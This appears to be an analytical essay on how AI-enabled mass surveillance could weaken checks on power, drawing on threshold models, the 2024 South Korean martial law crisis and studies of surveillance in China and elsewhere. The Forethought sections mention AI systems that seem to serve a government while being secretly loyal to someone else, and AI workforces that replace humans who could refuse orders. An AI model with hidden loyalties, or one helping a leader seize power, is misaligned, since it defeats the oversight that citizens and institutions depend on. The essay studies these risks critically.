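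Strict enforcement could even speed up reform. If every marijuana smoker were fined the same evening, senators' children would be among them, and the law might soon be repealed. This works best when many influential people break a law. It would have helped gay men less in the 1950s, because they were a small minority and their neighbours might have welcomed the fines.

A more serious objection is that most laws are not moral mistakes. Better enforcement would help women whose husbands beat them, workers whose employers steal their wages, and gay couples attacked by strangers in the street. It might also be fairer than leaving officers to choose which marijuana smokers to arrest.

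But these crimes have victims, who can often report them, and the police can then use targeted surveillance to investigate a suspect. When two adults consensually break the law together, neither is likely to call the police, so enforcing such a law thoroughly requires watching people nobody has accused. Mass surveillance would therefore make the biggest difference in enforcing the kind of law that Schneier and Penney worry about. However, the case for wider monitoring is much stronger for crimes whose victims cannot easily report them, such as child abuse.

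### "Nothing to hide"

Many people say surveillance does not bother them because they have nothing to hide, and they may be right about their own risk. For example, a retired accountant who never goes on a march will probably never suffer much from it.

People hide many things that are not wrong, such as an illness or a plan to leave a job. They also cannot know what will count as wrong later. A woman may record her periods in an app while abortion is legal, and that data may become evidence after her state bans abortion. Face recognition can also misidentify innocent people.

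The accountant also benefits when other people can keep secrets. If officials steal from the pension fund, somebody has to tell a journalist, and that source has a great deal to hide. Someone who accepts being watched therefore also accepts surveillance of the people who might protect them.

Stoycheff's experiment offers some evidence that people who believe they have nothing to hide may change what they say without feeling that they have lost anything. Pettit would add that a slave with a kind master may sincerely report being well treated but is still not free.

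### Whether the losses add up to a catastrophe

Most of these losses are moderate for each person, but surveillance can affect everyone in a country. If it makes life 1 per cent worse for 100 million people, they lose the equivalent of a million years of good life each year, about as much as if 25,000 people died with 40 years left to live. After 40 years, the total would equal a million such deaths, which is roughly the threshold Saeri and colleagues gave their experts for counting a harm as catastrophic.

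The 1 per cent is invented, and the studies so far cannot rule out a true figure ten times higher or lower. Some philosophers also reject adding up small harms across people in this way. They think no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death, and they could say the same about 100 million people each becoming a little more cautious.

Surveillance also harms people collectively, in ways that adding up individual losses misses. It hardly matters if one person stops reading about terrorism, but if a fifth of readers stop, voters know less about something on which their government spends billions. When a gay couple hide their relationship, their neighbours also lose a chance to change their minds about gay people.

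How long the losses last may matter most. East Germans seem to have recovered to some extent after the Stasi disappeared, and a country that can vote to end its surveillance might recover too. Its losses may be grave, and on a loose definition even catastrophic, but they do not permanently destroy its prospects unless something prevents the recovery. An entrenched government is the most obvious threat, although bad laws might also survive without one. If a country had begun enforcing its laws almost perfectly in 1950, it might still be punishing gay people today, even if it had changed its government every few years. But its voters would always have been able to end the surveillance, and there is little evidence that surveillance alone would stop them from wanting to.

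Moderate losses of liberty therefore seem to be a serious harm, but probably not an existential one unless the government also becomes entrenched. They could also make entrenchment more likely, because people who distrust one another, stay out of politics and keep unpopular opinions to themselves would struggle to remove a government that wants to stay in power.

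## How surveillance weakens the checks on those in power

A ruler who wants to stay in office against the public's wishes can fail in several ways. Crowds may protest, generals or party rivals may change sides, judges and journalists may obstruct the ruler, and subordinates may not carry out orders. Surveillance can help the ruler with all of these problems, though more with some than with others.

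### Stopping protest before it grows

Few people want to be the first to protest against a government that punishes protesters, but many will join a large crowd. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models this simply by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before that person will.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 have joined. Without the person with threshold 1, the protest stops at one person, because the person with threshold 2 is still waiting for a second. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid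 citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

The size of the protest depends on whom the police remove. Removing the person whose threshold is 60 would still leave 60 protesters, but removing the person whose threshold is 1 would leave only one. The person with a threshold of 1 is a follower rather than a leader and probably has no police file, so finding them in advance used to be almost impossible. But people reveal their thresholds when they write things like "I'll go if you're going", and a language model can search everyone's messages for such statements.

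A government might also stop the protest without arresting anyone. If fear of being identified raises every threshold by one, the thresholds run from 1 to 100 and nobody starts, even though people are nearly as willing to protest as before. Granovetter assumed that joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. Face recognition undermines this assumption, because with good enough cameras, police can identify thousands of marchers from recordings and visit them a week later.

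Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) made each simulated person's chance of joining rise smoothly as the crowd grew, so that people sometimes joined early or dropped out. In one version, the simulated people departed from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time. Small gaps in the list of thresholds then mattered much less, and protests that nobody was willing to start sometimes began by accident.

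Suppose that, in the crowd whose thresholds run from 1 to 100, the person with threshold 50 turns up by mistake and stays. The person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and soon there are fifty protesters. The police can prevent this only if they reach the first protester before anyone follows, so they need to watch continuously and can't rely on last month's list of suspects.

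The main objection is that repression can make people angry. If arresting the person with threshold 1 lowers everyone else's threshold by one, all 99 others join. The same arrest can therefore end or enlarge a protest, depending on whether it mostly frightens or enrages people. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, protesters filled the streets and helped to defeat him, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

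But everyone could see the soldiers Yoon sent to parliament. If a government quietly breaks up a protest while three people are still planning it, few others will hear about it. Backlash is therefore a better argument against crude repression than against the quiet kind that surveillance makes possible. Evidence is needed to establish how often quiet repression works, because Granovetter's model cannot show this.

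### Watching the ruler's own people

In an 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin quoted the cliché that "no person rules alone". Even Vladimir Putin cannot collect taxes himself or hold all the army's guns. A ruler needs officers, officials and party allies, and any of them might come to prefer a different ruler.

Coup plotters have the same trouble getting started as protesters. A general who would join a coup if ten others did has to find those ten, and approaching the wrong person may be fatal. Surveillance makes these early conversations more dangerous. Software that tracks every senior officer's phone could report that two generals who never used to meet have both switched off their phones on the same three evenings.

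A ruler can also use what surveillance reveals to decide whom to promote. Yeo In-hyung, who ran South Korea's military counterintelligence command, is suspected of compiling a "military blacklist" to fill the top ranks with officers sympathetic to martial law. He denies that the document was preparation for martial law, according to Financial News' *‘DCC Blacklist’ Yeo In-hyung* (2026). If the suspicion is correct, the vetting did not go far enough down the ranks, because much of the resistance to Yoon came from colonels and ordinary soldiers. Vetting every colonel by hand would take a lot of work, which AI could greatly reduce.

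Rulers also struggle to learn what people really think, because the more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say it. Ministers praise policies they expect to fail, and officers who would welcome the ruler's fall applaud every speech. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Macy and Evtushenko list it as one explanation for why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised so many people. In Granovetter's terms, nobody, including the rulers, knew people's thresholds for joining a revolt.

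AI might reduce this problem. A ruler who cannot trust what officers say in meetings can look at what they search for online, whom they call at night and whether they are moving their savings abroad. Loyalty is hard to fake across thousands of small records. Software may also include bad news that an aide would leave out for fear of hurting their career.

AI surveillance could also leave a ruler less well informed. Once officers know that software reads their private messages, they will profess loyalty there too, and the ruler will lose one of the few places where people were honest. Software that learns from past cases will also repeat past mistakes, so if the police used to jail people for being awkward, it will flag awkward people. And the people who choose what the system looks for and summarise its results may still tell the ruler what he wants to hear, as the Stasi did.

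Suppose 10 of a country's 1,000 senior officers are plotting against the ruler, and a system correctly classifies 90 per cent of plotters and 90 per cent of loyal officers. It would flag 9 plotters and 99 loyal officers. Investigators could check all 108 by hand, which they could not do with a list of a million citizens. But a nervous ruler might dismiss everyone flagged. The army would then lose about a tenth of its senior officers, and the rest would learn that loyalty does not protect them.

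AI will probably help rulers detect plots more than it helps them detect private opposition. Plotters have to meet and communicate, but someone who dislikes the ruler can hide it by doing nothing unusual. An officer who will refuse a crucial order is the hardest to detect, because he may not know he will refuse until the order comes.

Whoever runs the surveillance also becomes dangerous to others in power. Lavrenty Beria controlled the Soviet security services after Stalin died in March 1953, and his colleagues were so afraid of him that they had him arrested in June. Automating the work does not remove this danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, describes how a developer might build a system that appears to serve a government but is secretly loyal to someone else. If a dictator bought such a system to watch the generals, it would be a greater threat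 to the dictator than most of the generals are.

### Finding something on everyone

Most adults have broken some rule, for example by doing a job for cash without declaring it, giving a wrong answer on a form, or accepting a gift they should have reported. Governments ignore nearly all of this because they don't have the staff to pursue it. Forethought argues that cheap AI labour could let leaders make full use of powers they now use only in part, including by enforcing the law selectively against political opponents.

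Suppose a judge is about to rule against the president. Software searches ten years of the judge's tax returns, travel and messages and lists possible offences. A prosecutor then brings a case, or merely lets the judge know that there could be one. The charge may be true, which makes it harder for the judge to complain, but it is unfair because the prosecutor ignores the same offence when the president's friends commit it.

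Even people who have committed no offence may be vulnerable to the exposure of an affair or an illness. The FBI hoped to exploit this kind of vulnerability when it sent Martin Luther King recordings of his private life.

A ruler may need to coerce only a few people. Suppose a president controls 140 votes in a legislature of 300 and needs 151. If software finds something damaging about one in five of the other 160 members, the president has material on 32 of them and needs only 11 to give in.

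Mass surveillance is largely unnecessary for this, since a determined police force could investigate a few hundred legislators and judges by hand. This mechanism therefore depends less on AI than the others do. But investigators working by hand have to know whom to investigate. A teacher who stands for parliament for the first time has no police file, though she may have left twenty years of messages on various companies' servers. A government with access to bulk records can look into her past the day she announces her candidacy. It can do the same to her donors, her assistant and the reporter who interviews her.

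Targets can also fight back. A judge can admit an affair before anyone else reveals it. Newspapers can show that the president's allies did the same things and were never charged, and an opposition that expects to win the next election can promise to investigate them. These defences work fairly well in a country with independent courts and newspapers, but they weaken with each judge or editor who gives in.

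### Replacing people who could refuse

Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power" throughout history. It warns that leaders could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. A good recent example of the check is the night of 3 December 2024 in Seoul, when some soldiers were reluctant to carry out President Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law orders.

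Yoon declared martial law at 22:27 and sent troops to the National Assembly, whose members were hurrying there to vote against it. In *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, Won (2025) describes how officers at several points failed to do what their superiors wanted:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had to approve flights over Seoul, turned away the helicopters carrying troops three times because nobody would explain clearly what the flight was for. This delayed them by about 40 minutes.
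- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly. He told his troops to stay on the other side of a bridge.
- Seven military lawyers objected to an order to search the election commission and seize its servers.

The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers who did go to the election commission stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby shop. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) reports that the commander of an airborne brigade kept the live ammunition to himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians. At 01:02 the Assembly called for an end to martial law, and the troops withdrew.

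Gaps in surveillance also contributed to the failure. According to The Asia Business Daily, Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said Yeo told him that an arrest team had set out without knowing where its targets were. Hong said Yeo then read out a list of names and asked for their locations. The list included the speaker of the Assembly and the leaders of both main parties. Hong did not help find them.

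Yeo also asked the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, to track 15 politicians. Cho later testified that he told Yeo this required a warrant, according to The Asia Business Daily's *George Ho* (the translated headline garbles Cho's name). If Yeo's officers had had a system with live phone locations, they could have tracked the politicians themselves, despite both men's refusals.

Cho told investigators that Yoon phoned him six times to order the arrest of lawmakers and that he never passed the orders on, according to The Korea Times (2024). But he did send police to the Assembly, and a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison for his part in the insurrection, Financial News (2026) reports.

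Five of the top commanders received sentences of between 9 and 18 years in September 2026 (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). Yeo received the longest sentence, and Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, received the shortest. Kwak had told parliament that he did not carry out Yoon's order to drag lawmakers out (ABC News, *South Korean investigators seek to question reluctant president over martial law*). Yoon received a life sentence in February (Connor, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*, 2026). He has appealed.

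Some of those who resisted may have done so to protect themselves. Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) mentions that soldiers may have moved slowly because they remembered that courts had punished participants in earlier coups. Several of the accounts also come from men who were facing trial and had good reason to stress their disobedience.

Citizens as well as officers helped defeat Yoon. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* describes how citizens blocked armoured vehicles with their bodies. But the Assembly needed time to gather enough members for a vote, and each delay gave it more time, whatever its motive.

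Software that approved flights and located phones would not stall on orders as people sometimes do. It would also leave fewer people who knew what was happening and might tell a newspaper. Edward Snowden could expose the NSA's surveillance because the agency needed thousands of people like him to run its systems.

Human refusal is arguably an unreliable check. Won notes that one army corps sent no troops after its legal director called the order illegal, but others sent them. Software might do better. A flight-control system could require a stated purpose, a tracking system could require a warrant number, and a general could not intimidate either system. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, but concedes that this is hard to specify when authorities disagree about what the law is, as they often do in a constitutional crisis. It also imagines a military system trained to obey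 both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first.

Watching people is also easier to automate than arresting them. A tracking system in Seoul could have shown the arrest teams where to go, but soldiers would still have had to drag the politicians out, and some were unwilling. Until machines can make the arrests, automating surveillance removes only some of the people who could refuse to take part.

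### Automated labour, weapons and a lead in AI

People who study concentrated power mostly worry about risks other than surveillance. Forethought's three main concerns are AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. In the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, Hadshar describes three routes: people could use AI to seize institutions, become rich enough to bypass them, or make it too hard for everyone else to understand what is going on. Surveillance appears in the profile's subtitle but isn't one of the three routes.

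Automated labour takes away people's bargaining power. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone who needs that many workers has to keep them reasonably willing. If machines do the work, strikes achieve nothing, so a ruler has little reason to find out who is organising them. Forethought adds that a government which gets its revenue from AI companies instead of taxpayers might neglect its citizens, as oil-rich governments often do.

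A coup leader who replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons might not need many. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

A lead in AI development could be a third route to power. If AI systems can do AI research, the first company or country to automate it might improve its systems so fast that nobody catches up. It could then outspend or outfight everyone else. None of these three routes requires reading the public's messages.

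Surveillance is most valuable to a ruler who still depends on people, because he needs to know which of them will refuse to cooperate. A ruler who had automated the army, the economy and the civil service would need it much less. Hadshar suggests that leaders certain of staying in power would have no rational motive to restrict speech or torture dissidents, though they might do so out of spite or fanaticism.

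So the importance of surveillance depends partly on timing. Language models can already search messages, but Forethought's scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems that existed when it published them in April 2025. Two of its three concerns also require governments or armies to have put AI in important positions. Someone who expects armies and civil services to be automated within a few years may reasonably worry more about who controls those systems, while anyone who thinks rulers will need human soldiers and officials for another thirty years should worry more about surveillance.

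The routes can also work together. Officers and engineers are likely to object if a president demands military AI that obeys him personally, and he could use surveillance to identify which of them to dismiss first. Surveillance could thus help him stay in power until he has that AI and no longer needs the surveillance.

### How power expands surveillance

Power also leads to surveillance. Cho, the police chief, told the court that he had not treated martial law as illegal at the time. He thought Yeo's request was unreasonable, but said he believed he should cooperate if it was lawful. The warrant requirement therefore protected the 15 politicians more than Cho did, and a president who controlled the legislature could have repealed it.

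Rulers may also ignore the rules. Yoon Geon-young, a lawmaker from the rival Democratic Party, alleges that the intelligence service extensively surveilled civilians and politicians under President Yoon and reported the results to him (The Asia Business Daily, *Yoon Geonyoung*). The allegation concerns a task force from January 2024, eleven months before martial law, whose official purpose was to block North Korean influence. It comes from a political opponent, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is plausible that a president would use an intelligence service he already controls to watch his rivals.

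Hadshar makes the general point that people in authority may be able to remove safeguards when they become inconvenient. This can create a loop. For example, a government weakens a court, the court can no longer restrict the government's access to phone records, and the government uses those records to put pressure on the remaining judges. The loop can break at any point, for instance if a judge goes to the newspapers or the government loses an election.

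The loop also makes history harder to interpret. If rulers who watch their populations closely stay in power longer, surveillance may be the reason, or rulers who were already secure may have had more time and freedom to build it.

### Companies

A company can use the same mechanisms on a smaller scale. It can read its employees' work messages to find out who is organising a union or talking to a reporter. It may also hold private information about the legislators and officials who regulate it, though it would risk prosecution if it blackmailed them.

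AI companies may come to matter more than this suggests. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Forethought's Tom Davidson pointed out that hundreds of people help develop a leading model. If a chief executive tried to make it serve his private interests, someone might notice and report it. Davidson fears that once AI can do their jobs, one person could give the orders without involving anyone else. Until then, an executive with such plans would have a strong reason to monitor the staff.

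Hadshar also imagines a company using AI to lobby each member of Congress individually, with tailored arguments and offers of help with re-election. Surveillance would make this lobbying more effective. A company that stored a congressman's conversations with its chatbot might know about his debts, his doubts about a bill and his fear of losing his seat. It could use this knowledge to influence him without threatening him, and he might never realise why its arguments were so persuasive.

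Companies can also check governments by refusing to hand over data or fighting demands in court. This check fails if the company and the government want the same thing. A firm that sells a surveillance system profits when officials use it more, and officials who depend on the system have a reason to treat the firm leniently.

Hadshar warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so. For example, a law might require a chatbot company to keep every conversation so that regulators can check for abuse. Those records would still exist when the next government took office, and it could use them to monitor users.

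## Evidence on whether surveillance keeps rulers in power

Rulers who watch their people closely may also have oil money or loyal troops, so it is hard to tell how much surveillance helps them stay in power. Researchers have made the most progress on this in China, where local governments installed surveillance systems at different times and left records of what they bought.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

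*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of the contracts were between face-recognition firms and police or other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

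When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition software there rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Police departments also bought more cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer people and putting more of them in desk jobs.

These purchases make it hard to measure whether the software works. Places with a lot of unrest buy a lot of face recognition, so a simple comparison could make the software seem to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which does not depend on what the police have bought. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in a given prefecture also protest. The economists estimated how much unrest the weather should have produced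 in each prefecture, then checked whether the weather had less effect where the police had more face recognition.

An extra standard deviation of past face-recognition contracts weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A spell of weather that would normally bring eight extra incidents would bring six in a prefecture with that much more software. The reduction was half or more where the police had bought both software and cameras, but cameras alone had no such effect.

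Although the weather is random, prefectures choose what to buy, and a well-run one might both buy new technology and have fewer angry residents. To test this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI contracts with public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found that these made no significant difference to unrest. Allowing for police hiring also hardly changed their result. These are good checks, but a police chief worried about unrest might also recruit informers or quietly pay off people with complaints, which the contracts would not record.

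The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. A drop in such incidents probably makes life easier for local officials, but it is weak evidence about whether the Communist Party will stay in power. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

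The other half of the study is about the firms. After a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49 per cent, including some for shops and other commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not seem to lose out. One likely reason for the contract winners' gains is that police contracts give firms money and data they can use to develop other products.

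Beraja suggests in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that some autocrats may be able to have both control and innovation, although people have often assumed they must choose between the two. That may be right for face recognition, where the police are a large customer with useful data, but applying it to a whole economy would go too far. A count of new products is also an imperfect measure of innovation because it includes many minor ones.

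Later work supports part of the finding. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper on a conference programme for August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The number of cameras alone was not reliably associated with a city's total. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, though some may have moved a block or so away. The city-level result is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the claim in *AI-tocracy* that cameras matter mainly when software can identify the people they record.

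The Chinese state also relies on many people for surveillance. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) describes neighbourhood agents in red armbands who visit residents, keep records and settle complaints. Many neighbourhoods score agents monthly out of ten and deduct up to five points if a complaint turns into collective action. Guo found that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where there were more agents, but that more cameras made no difference. Unlike cameras, agents can promise to get the drains fixed or warn residents of the consequences if they keep complaining.

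The effect of surveillance on ordinary obedience may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people more compliant at first, but that they later get used to it and revise their view of the risks.

### Repressing more and buying off less

A ruler who cannot identify dangerous opponents can try to keep everyone fairly content, for example by spending more on pensions and clinics. Moderate critics may then stay at home, and the radicals alone will be too few to matter. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that once digital surveillance lets the police identify the radicals, arresting them costs less than keeping everyone content.

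Xu tested the idea on China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the police blacklist booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 did so later, so Xu could compare how spending changed in the two groups.

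Counties in the early group later spent 4 to 12 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others, depending on the statistical method. Their welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly. The shortfall in social spending was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, which therefore cannot fully explain it. This fits the theory that officials felt less need to buy support.

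The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Using a list of political prisoners compiled from human-rights groups' records, Xu found that pilot counties detained about 0.1 more people per county each year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so this nearly doubled the rate. The result held when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is harshest.

The increase comes to roughly 63 extra recorded prisoners a year across all 660 counties, which would have about 330 million residents if they were of average size. The list surely misses many people, but such a small increase relative to the population illustrates how targeted repression can be nearly invisible to anyone who is not a target.

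Some of Xu's measures are crude. Security budgets also fund ordinary policing, and one measure of public goods is the cotton harvest, which depends on much besides the government. By 2017, the number of political prisoners in the pilot counties had fallen back to the level elsewhere. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents had learned to hide. These explanations would have opposite implications for how secure the government is, and the data are not enough to tell them apart.

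The study is good evidence that better information leads to more arrests and less generosity, but it does not measure whether the arrests made rulers more secure.

### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in China's far west, is the most extreme case of surveillance combined with force. From 2017 the authorities held perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps without trial. They also recruited tens of thousands of police, built thousands of small police stations and set up checkpoints where officers scanned faces and searched phones. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which links police records across the region, was one part of this campaign.

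According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and arrested another 706. The platform supplied names quickly, but mass detention also required open camps and police willing to fill them.

The government could probably have detained a similar number of people without the platform. In 1944 Stalin's police deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush in about a week, using lorries and trains. A government willing to punish people for their religion or ethnicity doesn't need much information about each of them.

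Software probably mattered more outside the camps, where it let the police follow the movements of millions of people who still went to work and to market. Without it, the police would have needed many more officers. But all these measures arrived within a few years of one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the lack of open dissent in the region. Xinjiang shows what a state can do with both surveillance and overwhelming force, so it is a poor guide to what surveillance does for a government with much less force.

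### Selling surveillance abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than their imports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, would predict, and they were especially likely to buy it from China. Mature democracies bought more in absolute terms, averaging 18 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies.

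Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate around the same time. Mature democracies showed neither pattern. The timing does not show that the cameras caused the deterioration, because a government that has decided to crush its opponents may buy cameras and put pressure on judges in the same year.

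Evidence from Africa is mixed. Gagliardone (2020) concludes that greater Chinese financing of communications did not make the recipient countries more authoritarian, though some governments had abused Chinese-built surveillance systems. A later Institute of Development Studies report mapped smart-city surveillance in 11 African countries, all of which had Chinese equipment. According to the South China Morning Post, the researchers found that governments frequently used these systems against opponents and peaceful activists. These findings are compatible, because a phone network is different from a police camera system, and a government can spy on its opponents without becoming more authoritarian than it was.

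Spying on opponents does not guarantee election victory. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Both countries held elections in 2021. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, won, but Zambia's president, Edgar Lungu, lost and left office.

### How autocracies end

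*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) examines how dictatorships have fallen since 1946. Coups brought down about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests brought down 16 per cent. Of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups brought down 9 per cent and protests 23 per cent. The typical dictatorship had governed for about ten years in the first period and almost 25 in the second.

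Digital technology is not the only possible explanation for this longer life. Coups, for example, also became rarer, and that change began before face recognition worked well. Frantz and colleagues therefore compared dictatorships using an index of digital repression based on experts' ratings of each country.

A one-point rise on this index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of a protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58 per cent, so the effect was modest. Increases in digital repression also coincided with more torture and political killing, which so far counts against the idea that surveillance will let dictators rule with less violence.

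The results on survival are weaker. In one comparison between countries, an extra point of digital repression was associated with a drop of 1.3 percentage points in the yearly risk of collapse, from an average of 3.7 percent. If those risks stayed constant, a regime could expect to last about 42 years instead of 27. But the result was not statistically significant with two other standard methods, and it nearly disappeared when Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time. Dictatorships that use more digital repression may last longer, but there is no good evidence that increasing it prolongs their rule. The same pattern would appear if secure rulers had more time to build such systems.

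The index is also a poor measure of surveillance. Only one of its six parts measures monitoring, and that part covers only social media. The others cover censorship, internet shutdowns and state-controlled alternatives to social media. A country can score highly by switching off the internet, which also stops the government from reading what people write online.

Some rulers of countries with high scores have still lost power. Tunisia, Sudan and Bangladesh all ranked in roughly the top fifth of the dictatorships on the index. Tunisia's president fled in 2011, the army removed Sudan's in 2019 after months of protest, and Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in August 2024.

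Bangladesh is a useful case because its government had a national monitoring centre that could intercept calls and internet traffic, and its police knew who was leading the student protests. In late July 2024 detectives held six of the organisers and had them read out a statement calling off the campaign. The protests continued without them. Security forces killed hundreds of people, which brought more people onto the streets, and eventually the army would not keep shooting to save the government. By then the crowds were so large that knowing who the organisers were was of little use.

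Nepal is a weaker counterexample. In September 2025 its government blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people, already angry about corruption, protested. Police shot 19 people dead on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next day. But Nepal had an elected government and nothing like China's surveillance system. The government could order companies to block platforms, but it probably could not read much of what people were planning on them. Its fall is better evidence of the dangers of censorship than of the limits of surveillance.

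In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns, and some people called for Xi Jinping to resign. The cameras did not prevent the protests, although the police later used phone data to find some of the protesters. Within weeks the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions. Some police forces may already have had software for spotting protests. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reports that the camera company Dahua launched a system in 2021 that raises an alarm when someone unfurls a banner, but that it is not known which forces use it.

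These cases show that surveillance is not enough to keep rulers in power when anger is widespread and soldiers are unwilling to fire, as East Germany's rulers also found in 1989. They are weaker evidence about AI surveillance, because none of the governments that fell is known to have had software that scanned the whole population's messages. Bangladesh's detectives also started looking for organisers when thousands of people were already following them.

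### Protesters in the United States

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform and Flock's number-plate network in the United States. They found that similar features helped authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected the features to differ. For example, police used data that other agencies had collected, and operators skipped required checks. The systems may still have different effects, because what happens to someone after a match also depends on courts and police.

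American police and federal agents have used such systems on protesters. The digital-rights group EFF examined logs of about 12 million searches of Flock's network from December 2024 to October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had together run hundreds of searches connected with protests, including some about the nationwide "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump. In June 2025 the border agency flew Predator drones over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. In Minneapolis in early 2026, agents reportedly scanned the faces of protesters and onlookers.

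None of this prevented very large protests. Millions of people joined the "No Kings" marches in June 2025 and again in October. Some people surely stayed away, especially immigrants who risked deportation, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

Identifying someone also gives the American government less power over them than it gives the Chinese government. In August 2025 a man in Washington threw a sandwich at a federal officer on camera. Prosecutors knew who he was, but a grand jury refused to indict him for a felony and a trial jury acquitted him of a lesser charge. Deportation officers face fewer such obstacles, so noncitizens have much weaker protection.

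Protest size is also a poor measure of surveillance's effect in a democracy, where governments usually lose power through elections. A president could tolerate every march and still use surveillance against candidates, donors or judges. It is slightly reassuring that Beraja and colleagues, using export data, found no decline in electoral institutions when mature democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI. But their data end in 2021, and a country's purchase of cameras for railway stations is weak evidence of what a determined president could do with tax records and private messages.

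### Plots, absent revolts and language models

Almost all these studies count protests, arrests or spending. None measures how well surveillance protects a ruler from generals and ministers, although for decades coups were the most common way dictatorships fell. Xu suggests that digital surveillance may make military takeovers less likely, because a ruler who can stop protests early depends less on the army. This is plausible but untested. If surveillance exposes a plot, the ruler may announce that a plotter has retired or been charged with corruption, and researchers would have no way of knowing that surveillance was involved.

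Revolts that never begin are also hard to study. A city may be quiet because people are content, because they are frightened, or because the police have visited their organiser. *AI-tocracy* partly addresses this problem by using weather to estimate how much unrest there would otherwise have been. But this method works only for small, frequent incidents. National revolts are too rare, so the method cannot show whether China would have had a revolution without its cameras.

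A study could easily miss even a large effect of surveillance on the survival of dictatorships. Suppose ten dictatorships had excellent surveillance for 17 years, and it halved their yearly risk of collapse from 3.8 to 1.9 per cent. We would expect about three of them to fall instead of five. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so although Frantz and colleagues found no clear effect, their result is only weak evidence that there is none.

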